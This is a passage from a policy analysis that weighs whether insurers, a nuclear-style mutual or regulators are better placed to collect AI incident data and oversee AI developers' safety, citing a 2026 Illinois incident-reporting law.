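CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked the means to inspect their customers, and that AI insurers could do better with shared incident data, common standards and independent checks. This is inconsistent with the same report's claim that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, which weakens its case. Shared data, standards and checks also wouldn't stop insurers from competing for customers by asking fewer questions.

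A better counterexample from Trout and colleagues is the nuclear mutual, whose members can't easily switch to a more lenient insurer. But nuclear operators mostly serve different areas, and the public blames them all when one has an accident. AI developers compete directly for the same customers and may be much less willing to show one another their safety problems.

Both sides agree that somebody should collect the data. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to gather them. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A regulator could act on those reports whether or not any insurer used them to set a premium.
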